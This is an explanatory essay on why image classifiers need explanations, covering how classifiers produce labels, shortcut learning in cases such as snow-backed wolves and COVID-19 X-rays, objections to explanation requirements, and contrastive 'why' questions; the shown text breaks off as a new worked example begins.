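# Why image classifiers need explanations of their decisions, and what makes an answer to "why this label?" satisfying

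## What an image classifier does, and why its label comes without a reason

An image classifier is a computer program that takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, together with a score for every label on the list. For a photograph of an animal, the label might be "wolf"; for a medical scan, "tumour" or "no tumour". The program's builders train it using an automatic procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers inside it until its labels mostly agree with those people have already given to example images. Nobody writes down the rules by which it arrives at a label, and it returns only the label and the scores. People who have to act on the label, or who are affected by the resulting decision, often ask why the program gave that label and not another. The research field of explainable AI has grown up around trying to answer them.

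### Training on labelled images

A computer represents a colour photograph as a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel (for red, green and blue). The 800 by 600 pixel example in *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, contains 1,440,000 numbers. Nothing in the grid marks where an animal stops and the ground begins, and if the photographer moves the camera a little, all the pixels change while the animal stays the same.

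This is why programmers gave up on writing the rules by hand. They can write out the steps for sorting a list of numbers, but Krishna (2026) says in *Image Classification*, a University of Washington lecture, that there is "no obvious way to hard-code the algorithm for recognizing a cat". Researchers did write programs that find edges and corners, but it is hard to write rules for recognizing a cat from a collection of edges.

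So the builders work from examples. They collect labelled images, run a learning procedure on them, and then check the resulting classifier on images the procedure never used. The collections can be very large. ImageNet, which was used in a well-known competition that a neural network won in 2012, had more than a million training images and a thousand labels for them, according to Bengio, LeCun and Hinton in *Deep Learning for AI*.

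LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described the learning procedure in an earlier review for *Nature*. The program takes in a training image and gives each label a score. Before training, the right label is unlikely to have the highest score. A formula called the objective function, or loss, measures the error, which is how far the scores are from the desired ones. The program also contains adjustable numbers called weights, which the three researchers liken to knobs. A typical system of 2015 could have hundreds of millions of them. For each weight, the procedure works out whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the error and by how much, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this over many small batches of images until the average error stops falling.

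Each training image is labeled with a single word. Bengio and colleagues point out that a label from a list of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits. For a thousand labels, that is just under 10 bits, while the photograph contains more than a million numbers. The person who typed "wolf" may have had excellent reasons, such as the length of the muzzle, but did not record them, and the loss has no term for them. Suppose one set of weights produces the label "wolf" from the muzzle, and another produces it from something that merely happens to accompany wolves in the training photographs. If both give the same scores, the training procedure has no basis for preferring the first.

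### From pixels to scores

The simplest possible classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, once for each label. Krishna works this through for a toy image of four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and the labels "cat", "dog" and "ship". The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the constant is 1.1:

(0.2 × 56) − (0.5 × 231) + (0.1 × 24) + (2.0 × 2) + 1.1 = −96.8

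The weights for "dog" give a score of 437.9, and those for "ship" give 60.75 (the slide shows 61.95, which is the sum before the constant is added). The classifier picks the label with the highest score, which is "dog".

One round of weighted sums is not enough to classify real photographs. LeCun and colleagues illustrate this with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks much like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have very different pixels, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may be nearly identical. Weighted sums of raw pixels cannot group the first pair and separate the second. A deep neural network, the usual kind of image classifier today, therefore stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between them (most often, turning every negative result into zero). The first layer typically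 responds to edges at particular angles and positions, the second to arrangements of edges, and later ones to combinations that correspond to parts of familiar objects. The last layer outputs the scores.

LeCun and his co-authors list some of the final scores a classifier gave one photograph of a Samoyed: 16 for "Samoyed", 5.7 for "papillon", 2.7 for "Pomeranian", 1.0 for "Arctic fox", and so on down to 0.4 each for "white wolf" and "Siberian husky". The classifier scores every label it has, including the ones no person would consider.

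### From scores to probabilities

Scores of this kind, also called logits, can be negative and have no fixed scale, so most classifiers convert them into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If the score for label *i* is *s<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where *e* is the constant 2.718… and the sum underneath runs over all the labels. Raising *e* to the power of the score makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values add up to 1.

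Suppose a classifier with only two labels, "wolf" and "husky", scores a photograph of a husky 7.0 for "wolf" and 5.5 for "husky". Then e<sup>7.0</sup> is about 1,097 and e<sup>5.5</sup> is about 245, so the probability of "wolf" is 1,097 / (1,097 + 245), or about 82%, and "husky" gets the other 18%.

The program computes the 82% from the two scores alone, so even if we read it as confidence, it gives no information about what in the photograph raised the "wolf" score. A classifier whose "wolf" score rises with pointed muzzles and one whose "wolf" score rises with white backgrounds could both print 82% for the same picture. The figure depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 107.0 and 105.5 would also give 82%.

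The probability of "wolf" also depends on which other labels are on the list. If a third label, "coyote", is added with a score of 6.5, the probability of "wolf" drops to about 55%, although neither the photograph nor the "wolf" score has changed. And because the probabilities must add up to 1, even a picture of a teapot would have 100% shared out between the animals. Real photographs often don't have exactly one correct label. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), annotators rechecked 31,250 ImageNet images and found more than one correct label for 37.9% of them and no correct label for 4.3%.

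A high probability doesn't guarantee the right answer. In a worked example from Stanford CS231n, an image of a cat gets a score of 3.2 for "cat", and 5.1 and −1.7 for two wrong labels. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 13%, 87% and almost zero, so the classifier gives 87% to a wrong label. Training is meant to reduce such errors. But even if a classifier's probabilities were exactly right, so that 82 of every hundred scans it marked "tumour" at 82% did show a tumour, a radiologist would know how often to expect a mistake but not what in a particular scan led to the label.

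### Why no reason comes with the label

Some older programs could give reasons. MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the rules that contributed to a diagnosis, because people had written each rule by hand in terms doctors already understood. Bengio and colleagues contrast that tradition of hand-designed rules and symbols with the one that produced neural networks, in which people design only the procedure for adjusting the connections and the data determine the rest.

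An image classifier built as a deep neural network has no rules to list. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, describe deep neural networks as "complex non-linear functions with algorithmically generated coefficients". The coefficients are the network's weights. An algorithm set them through millions of small adjustments, and nobody wrote any of them to stand for "ear" or "snow".

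The label comes without a reason even when nothing about the classifier is secret. A developer with full access can print every multiplication that led from the pixels to the score of 7.0 for "wolf", but the printout wouldn't explain the label, because it would be an enormous list of products of unnamed quantities. Some of these quantities may correspond to things people have words for, like the edges and object parts that LeCun and colleagues mention, but someone has to investigate to find out which, since they have no names after training. Later layers also combine the same features in many different ways, so even a part of the network that responds to ears need not be specific to "wolf".

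### Three cases, and who asks

The best-known example of a label that needs a reason is a husky labelled "wolf". It comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which describes a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 images picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. A field biologist might use a classifier like that to sort photographs from a forest camera. She is a practitioner, meaning a person who acts on the label in her work, and she wants to know whether to count this animal as a wolf. The developer, who built the classifier and can change it, wants to know whether something in the training images caused the mistake, because the classifier may then repeat it in the next thousand photographs.

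The second case is a patient whose scan a classifier labels "tumour" or "no tumour". The practitioner is a radiologist, who can look at the scan herself and wants an explanation she can check against it. The patient is an affected person, someone about whom others make a decision, and usually cannot read a scan. He may ask why just as urgently when the label is "no tumour" and he still has the symptoms that sent him to the hospital. An auditor working for the hospital or a regulator may also ask. The auditor has to judge whether the classifier is fit for use across thousands of patients, and treats any single scan as one piece of evidence.

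Chockler and Halpern, who use the tumour classifier as an example, say that a good explanation can increase a user's confidence in the result or, if it makes no sense, suggest that something is wrong with the system. Both uses matter to the radiologist. A developer or an auditor will mostly care about the second, and may find an explanation most useful when it lowers confidence.

In the third case, a bank refuses someone credit after a model has scored their application. The applicant is the affected person, the loan officer who passes on the refusal is the practitioner, and an auditor may want to know whether the model treats some group of applicants unfairly. These people also have access to different information. The bank's developers have the weights and the training data, the loan officer probably has the application and a score, and the applicant may have only a letter.

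### Pixels and named figures

Unlike the models in the other two cases, credit models mostly do not use images. They use a table of figures such as income, existing debt and months in the current job. The applicant asks the same kind of question as the patient (why this decision about me?), but the material for an answer is different, because each figure in the table was collected under a name before training began.

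The difference shows up even in the simplest kind of model. In the four-pixel example above, the second pixel has a weight of −0.5 for "cat", so making that pixel brighter by 10 lowers the "cat" score by 5. This doesn't explain the label, because the second pixel may fall on fur in one photograph and on sky in the next. If the same weight is applied to a column headed "existing debt, in thousands", an applicant can understand that 10,000 more in debt lowers the score by 5. The applicant can also ask the bank to correct the debt if it was recorded wrongly, whereas a patient can't realistically dispute the value of a single pixel.

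Named inputs only partly explain a decision, however. A credit model can be a neural network, in which case the applicant can learn which inputs it used without learning how it combined them. Some of the inputs may be scores from another company's model, with little information beyond a name. Still, an input like "your existing debt" already has a name, while someone has to identify the relevant parts of an image ("the ears", "the pale patch at the upper left") before an explanation can refer to them.

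### Models that answer in words

A newer kind of program, the vision-language model, seems to avoid this difficulty. It takes in images and text and answers in text. People now use such models to label images, including for medical diagnostics and identifying dangerous species, according to Kisel and colleagues. Because the model writes freely, someone has to match its answer to the list of labels, and even a model that is given the full list and told to choose from it sometimes replies with a label that is not there. On the corrected ImageNet labels, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was right for 82.4% of the images, compared with 90.0% for the best conventional classifier tested. Stronger models have appeared since, so the size of that gap is probably out of date.

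Unlike a conventional classifier, these models let a user type "why wolf?" and get a reply. The model may write that the animal has a long muzzle and a thick grey coat, which is the kind of reason the biologist wanted. But the model computes this reply from learned numbers, as it did the label, and it can write a sensible sentence about the muzzle even if the muzzle had no effect on the label. If the photograph shows a husky standing in snow, the user can't tell from the reply alone whether the muzzle contributed to the label or the model relied on the snow instead.

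## Why accuracy alone does not remove the need for explanation

The biologist with the husky photograph might decide that she doesn't need to know what the label rests on. If the classifier is right 95 times out of 100, she can live with the occasional mistake, and an account of muzzles and snow would only take up her time. Whether that is sensible depends on where the 95 came from. Builders usually get such a figure from test images, the labelled images they kept out of training. The argument against relying on it alone has three premises and a conclusion:

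1. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so they share the same accidents.
2. A classifier can label the test images correctly by using those accidents.
3. People act on the labels in places where the accidents no longer hold.
4. So high accuracy on the test images doesn't show what a label rests on, or that the labels will still be right elsewhere.

A shortcut is a feature that happens to go with the right label in the training images but fails elsewhere, such as snow behind wolves. Test accuracy can't show whether a classifier uses shortcuts.

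### Test images with the same accident

Researchers often call classifiers that use shortcuts "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that became a scientific sensation around 1900 because he could supposedly count. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), careful examination showed that Hans relied on subtle facial expressions of the people questioning him, and he couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face. More demonstrations with a visible questioner would presumably have gone just as well, without revealing how he got his answers.

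Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found the same thing in how a photo classifier assigned the label "horse". Its training and test images came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs for comparing classifiers. About one in five horse pictures had a source tag, a small piece of text in a corner. Because the test images also included tagged pictures, a classifier that looked for the tag would label those horses correctly. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that the images came from an automatic search of the photo site Flickr, and that neither the competition's organisers nor its participants noticed the tags for many years.

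Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed the tags through a heat map, an overlay marking the pixels estimated to have mattered for the label. In some horse photographs, it marked the lower left corner, where the tag was. They then edited pictures to test whether the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting it out significantly weakened the decision for "horse", and adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

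Builders can also create an accidental correlation when they assemble the images. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported classifiers that accurately detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, point out that many of these groups took their positive images from one source and their negative ones from another. The three researchers assembled a similar set, with 408 positive X-rays that others had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and negatives from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources then correlates with the diagnosis, including the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side and the arrows added to figures for publication. Setting aside a tenth of the positive images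 for testing doesn't reveal the problem, since they have the arrows too.

### How far an accident can carry a classifier

Shortcuts can determine the labels of more than a few odd images. The clearest measurement of how much they can contribute to a classifier's performance comes from a study of pneumonia detection. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They rebuilt *CheXNet* (2017), a neural network whose developers had claimed it detected pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists".

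The share of images labeled "pneumonia" varied widely between hospitals: 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Someone who knew only which hospital an X-ray came from could therefore make a good guess at its label. Zech and colleagues measured how well this works using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Ranking the patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

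The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score is higher because AUC measures how often the network ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without it. In the combined set, most patients with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai and most of the others from the NIH, so a network that recognises the hospital will put most pairs in the right order, but this doesn't help it rank patients from the same hospital.

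Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Removing it wouldn't have solved the problem, because most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify an NIH X-ray.

This made the shortcut likely but did not prove that the strength of the accidental link between hospital and pneumonia affects the result. To test this, the researchers created five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a network on each set. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

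| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from these two hospitals | AUC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A developer choosing among the five networks by the usual test would pick the one with 0.899, which had the lowest AUC in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the figures in that column are imprecise, and I wouldn't read much into the order of the lower ones. The gap between the two result columns is statistically clear for all four unbalanced sets and practically absent for the balanced one.

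### Where the accident stops holding

The third premise needs the least defence, since people build classifiers to use them on new images. How much accuracy classifiers lose on those images varies a great deal. Zech and colleagues found a significant drop in three of five comparisons. Their network trained on data from both hospitals fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but the networks trained on data from one hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital.

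The COVID-19 classifiers did worse. When DeGrave and colleagues tested theirs on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance. They looked for benign explanations, but the drop persisted with simpler networks and when they counted a patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image. They also trained a classifier on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, and it too performed well on images from its own source and poorly on others.

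To test one suspected shortcut, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letter that marks left or right on a positive X-ray with the one on a negative X-ray. The classifier's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a greater effect than the letter on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. The heat maps sometimes marked the lungs, so the classifier did pick up some signs of disease, but the researchers conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of its performance.

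An accidental correlation can also fail within a single clinic, from one photograph to the next. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of a skin cancer classifier that was approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without a mark from a violet surgical pen. Based on the percentages they report, the classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the benign moles as melanoma without ink and 58 with ink. When the researchers cropped the marked photographs to show only the lesion, it flagged 3.

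The classifier found 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it, but pen marks raised the risk of a false alarm for a harmless mole from about one in six to more than half. The researchers think the melanomas in the training images may have had ink on them more often than the moles did. That would make sense if doctors tend to mark lesions they already suspect, but it remains a guess. The test did establish that ink changed the classifier's results, because it compared the same lesions with and without ink.

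### What the test result leaves open

Two classifiers can pass the same test by relying on different evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the classifier that used the source tag with a deep neural network trained on the same photographs, and both did very well on the test images for "horse". The network's heat map marked the horse and its rider, and cutting out the tag left its decision virtually unchanged. A buyer could not have learned from the two accuracy figures which classifier to use in a real stable.

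The network did use a shortcut, however. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. In photographs of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, extending the sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of "aeroplane". Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this when they checked heat maps for all 20 categories by eye. They found it only with a program that sorted the heat maps into groups.

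Test accuracy can rank the worse of two classifiers higher. *Why Should I Trust You?* gives an example with text, where the cause is easier to see. Two classifiers sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "atheism" and "Christianity". The first labeled 94.0% of the test messages correctly. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many accidental clues from its data, labeled only 88.6% correctly. On 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, the first classifier dropped to 57.3%, not much better than guessing, and the second got 69.0%. One of the clues was the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. It occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

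The same researchers built the husky and wolf classifier to find out whether people could tell that it was flawed. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose. The researchers showed ten photographs with the classifier's labels to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight labels were right, but a husky on snow was labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow was labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the same questions after seeing the same photographs with explanations, which showed the parts of each image that had counted most towards its label.

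| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ten people with training in the subject were ready to trust a classifier that detected snow. That finding is more solid than the change after the explanations, which is harder to interpret because no second group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. People who hear the same question again may suspect that they missed something. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations lower trust only in bad classifiers or in classifiers generally. Anybody can see and name the snow once it is marked, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations reveal shortcuts that nobody suspects, which is a harder question.

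### Medical classifiers since 2020

All these experiments date from 2016 to 2020 and used networks that are small by present standards. The argument doesn't depend on size, though, because a larger network has the same training labels and test images to go by. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in March 2025, still names shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable COVID-19 classifiers for medical images. The paper adds that the problem isn't limited to COVID-19 or to particular kinds of network, and that more data doesn't necessarily help. These statements summarize earlier research and aren't new measurements, but its authors considered the problem current enough to write software that inspects collections of X-rays before anyone trains on them.

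Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 classifier performed worse on later X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on X-rays up to February 2021 and 0.67 on a second set that ran until January 2022. This drop doesn't show that the classifier relied on a shortcut, since patients and practice may have changed. To investigate, the researchers tried four strategies, which included retraining on the newer images and dividing the older ones up again 200 times.

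None of this shows how many classifiers in hospitals today rely on shortcuts, and I don't think anyone could work it out from their published accuracy.

### The objection from drugs that nobody understands

One objection to requiring explanations is that a hospital should judge a tumour classifier as it judges a drug, by careful proof that it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies mood. Few people think doctors should have waited for an explanation. Other treatments came with a convincing explanation and did harm. For many years surgeons removed the whole breast and the muscle beneath it because a theory of how cancer spreads seemed to require it, until trials showed that patients survived just as long after smaller operations. On this view, a hospital that rejects the more accurate of two classifiers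 because nobody can explain it will miss more tumours.

I think most of this objection is right. Zech and colleagues themselves call for tests in real use at a variety of sites, which are about the closest equivalent to a drug trial. If a classifier had passed such tests, a radiologist could reasonably rely on it without a theory of why it works. The objection therefore defeats the demand that no one use a classifier until such a theory exists.

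Aspirin is the same molecule in Indiana as in New York, but the images given to a classifier depend on the scanner, the software and the technicians' habits. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly distinguished portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards in all 6,254 images. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was also more common in the ward images (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could have used the type of machine as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia even within one hospital. If this hospital ran an excellent trial of a classifier and replaced its scanners a year later, a developer or auditor who knew that the labels depended on the lungs would have some basis for judging whether the result still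 applied. With only the trial's figures, they would have to repeat the trial after every such change or hope that the result still applied.

A trial also can't help with a disagreement over a single image. When a radiologist sees nothing in a scan that the classifier labels "tumour", she can't learn from an error rate where to look again, or that there is a pen mark at the edge of the picture.

The hospital may also not have to choose between accuracy and explanation. A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, for a classifier that was not built to be readable, so it leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged. Critics reply that such explanations only approximate what happens inside the classifier. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, argues that even approximations can help users understand how a system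 behaves, make the clinician and the system more accurate as a team, and help clinicians justify decisions. The surgeons' mistake is a reason for caution, because a false explanation that sounds right could do more damage than no explanation.

### The objection that people cannot explain themselves either

An experienced radiologist may see that something is wrong with a scan before she can say what, and the reasons she later gives may be partly reconstructed. Nobody can inspect her brain to find out. If a hospital accepts her judgement but rejects a classifier's label because it comes without a reason, it seems to apply a double standard, possibly favouring the less accurate of the two. The philosopher Alex John London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to diagnose and predict, and underestimate the value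 of statistical methods.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants a complete account of how the pixels led to the label, since no colleague asks a radiologist for anything like that. Colleagues do ask her where the tumour is, why she thinks it isn't a cyst, and whether she would say the same if the shadow were on the other side. Her answers may be imperfect, but colleagues can compare them with the scan. Someone who wants answers of that kind about a classifier's label is applying the same ordinary standard, and the reply doesn't remove the need for them.

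There are even reasons to ask for somewhat more explanation from a classifier than from a radiologist. Its mistakes can be very different from a radiologist's. DeGrave and colleagues' heat maps marked the edges of the X-ray, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to assess COVID-19. Doctors' long experience of how other doctors go wrong would not have led them to suspect the edge of the image. Also, every hospital that buys the same classifier gets the same shortcut, whereas two radiologists who read a scan independently probably won't both be misled by a pen mark.

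It is also much easier to experiment on a classifier than on a person. Researchers can paste a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari and rerun the classifier as many times as they like, whereas a person might remember the previous picture and try to be consistent. If better answers are this easy to get, asking for them seems fair. Human experts surely use some shortcuts too, but that seems to me a reason to check them more often, which would also remove the double standard.

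### The objection that further tests are cheaper

The most practical objection is that the argument about shortcuts is correct, but the remedy is better tests. If the test images share accidental patterns with the training images, we can use test images that don't. We can try the classifier at another hospital, or count its errors separately for wolves on grass and moles with ink. The cases in this section strongly support this objection. Zech and colleagues found the problem with the pneumonia classifier by testing it in Indiana and varying the training data, and they call heat maps "inexact". In the skin cancer study, marking 130 lesions with a pen was enough to reveal the problem.

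Researchers can look for some shortcuts even before there is a classifier to explain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs, called "detectives", that each check a collection of X-rays for one shortcut. If a detective can tell the COVID-19 images from the others better than chance, the collection contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection compiled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

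Tests like these are usually stronger evidence than a heat map, and they may often be enough for an auditor who has to approve or reject a classifier. However, they have two gaps.

Some shortcuts work across hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals as well as at the old one. If more men than women test positive in both places, a classifier can use sex to gain accuracy in both without detecting disease. Zech and colleagues discuss a similar problem with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a tube in the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube, and a classifier might learn to detect tubes. It could do well in any hospital that uses the same treatment. But it would miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and still need the diagnosis, because they don't have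 a tube yet.

A separate count for patients without tubes would expose this at once, but only after someone had thought of tubes. The second gap is that testing a subgroup requires a suspicion about which subgroup matters. Explanations can provide that suspicion. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at a heat map before they cut out any tags, and DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters on the X-rays because heat maps had marked them. In both cases the researchers used the explanation to decide what to edit, and the edited images provided the proof. But Zech and colleagues discovered the reversed emergency images by looking through the X-rays themselves.

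Developers can also use explanations to work out what to repair after a poor test result. When the score fell from 0.76 to 0.67, Shenouda and colleagues could tell that something had changed, but not what needed fixing.

Finally, more testing would not give the patient the explanation he asked for. Even if the hospital told him that the classifier does equally well on men and women, at five sites and on three makes of scanner, he would still not know what in his own scan had led to the label. Whether anyone owes him that information is a moral and legal question that accuracy figures can't settle.

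## The different questions people ask about a label

When a classifier labels a patient's scan "no tumour", the patient may want to know what in the scan led to that label, why the label wasn't "tumour", how likely it is to be wrong, or whether the doctors should have relied on it. People ask all of these questions with the same "why?", and a correct answer to one can be useless as an answer to another.

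### Six questions in one word

The table lists six questions that "why this label?" can stand for, as three different askers might put them.

| Question | Field biologist: a husky labelled "wolf" | Radiologist: a scan labelled "tumour" | Applicant: a refusal of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this label at all? | What in the photograph led to "wolf"? | What in the scan led to "tumour"? | What in my application led to the refusal? |
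| Why this rather than that? | Why "wolf" rather than "husky"? | Why a tumour rather than a harmless cyst? | Why a refusal rather than a smaller loan? |
| What would change it? | Would the label be the same without the snow? | Would it be the same if the shadow were smaller? | What would I have to change to get the loan? |
| How sure is it? | How often is "wolf" wrong for pictures like this? | How many scans with this score show no tumour? | Was I a borderline case? |
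| How does the system decide in general? | What separates wolves from huskies for this classifier? | Which signs count across all scans? | What counts against applicants at this bank? |
| Was it right to decide so? | Is snow a good reason to call an animal a wolf? | Do the signs in the scan support the label? | Is it fair to refuse someone for this? |

A counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision, can answer the third question. A well-tested probability or an error rate can answer the fourth. The fifth is about the classifier rather than any one image, so it is more useful to developers and auditors than to the patient.

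The last question is a request for a justification. Tim Miller's survey of research on how people explain things to each other, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), distinguishes justifying a decision from explaining it. A justification gives reasons to think the decision is good, but doesn't have to describe how it was made. A radiologist who sees a tumour in the scan can justify the label "tumour" even if the classifier based it on a pen mark.

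Miller also uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two meanings of "why?", which are "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, while ball bearings are round because their designers made them that way for a purpose. An applicant who asks why the bank refused them may well mean both. The model's weights can help answer "how come?", but only people at the bank can answer "what for?" by saying what they hoped to achieve by counting short employment against an applicant.

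### What users ask, according to designers

Researchers who collected users' questions arrived at similar lists. In *Assessing demand for intelligibility in context-aware applications*, Lim and Dey (2009) crowdsourced questions about programs that adapt to their user's situation and sorted the questions into types, including "why", "why not", "how", "what if", "what else" and certainty. According to Miller, "why not" questions were common in Lim and Dey's studies.

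Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, started with existing explanation methods and listed the questions each could be used to answer. Their question bank has nine categories. Six are about the model's logic and its decisions: how, why, why not, what if, how to be that (what would have to change to get a different result) and how to still be this (what could change without altering the result). The other three are about the training data, the output and the performance. They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, who went through the categories on cards and described what users of their products ask.

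Of the 170 user questions from the interviews, 124 fit the bank. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the other 46 as specific to one product. The remaining 24 included follow-up questions (why does the system use that feature?) and questions about what a term means or how the system changes over time. Neither list has a category for questions about whether the decision was right.

The designers often ranked questions about a particular decision at the top, and such questions came up for every product, typically after a surprising result. The designers repeatedly ranked questions about performance at the bottom. Several doubted that a confidence score helps users, because users can't learn from it what to do next. Only three of the 170 questions were about what would have changed the result, although the designers saw possible uses for the answers.

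This ranking is indirect evidence. The designers spoke for their users, all worked for one company, and few of their products labelled images. "Why" and "why not" also shared a card, so we can't tell from the ranking which question users care about more. The designers' complaints are more informative, because several said that the available methods answered "why" but not "why not". One worked on a tool for managing stock and had tried LIME, the method that *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced. She said it could attribute a prediction of poor sales to a garment's boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference.

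### Fact and foil

Philosophers identified what such answers lack long before anyone criticized LIME. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen asks why Adam ate the apple. Someone who stresses "Adam" wants to know why it wasn't Eve, someone who stresses "apple" wants to know why it wasn't another fruit, and someone who stresses "ate" wants to know why he didn't, say, throw it away. Each emphasis gives the same question a different set of alternatives, which van Fraassen calls its contrast class.

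Peter Lipton, another philosopher, calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". In "why 'wolf' rather than 'husky'?", "wolf" is the fact and "husky" is the foil. A question with a foil is a contrastive question. The psychologist Denis Hilton argues that everyday explanations also answer contrastive questions, because they explain why a puzzling event occurred in one case and not in some contrasting case.

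An answer can be true and still fail because it applies equally to the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind. In an example from Miller, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. This explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot was a reason to do either.

Miller's other example is an imaginary program that labels pictures of small creatures. In its simplified scheme, spiders have eight legs, and beetles, bees and flies have six. "It has six legs" explains why a picture got the label "beetle" rather than "spider", although six legs alone don't make something a beetle. If the foil is "fly", the number of legs is irrelevant. Beetles and flies also both have two wings and no sting, so the answer has to be the number of eyes, two for beetles and five for flies.

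Lipton thinks contrastive questions are usually easier to answer than plain ones because the explainer needs only a difference between the fact and the foil, and can ignore everything they share. But the fact and the foil must share a lot, or it is hard to know where to begin. "Why 'wolf' rather than 'husky'?" is a sensible question, but wolves and teapots differ in so many ways that "why 'wolf' rather than 'teapot'?" has too many answers.

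The foil is easy to confuse with the counterfactual case that philosophers use to define causes. A foil is a different outcome, such as the label "husky". The counterfactual case is one in which a supposed cause is absent, such as the same photograph without snow. An investigator may need both, for example when removing the snow to see whether the label changes to "husky".

### One photograph, two true answers

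The husky photograph from the first section had a score of 7.0 for "wolf" and 5.5 for "husky". Suppose that each score is simply the sum of what three features add to it:

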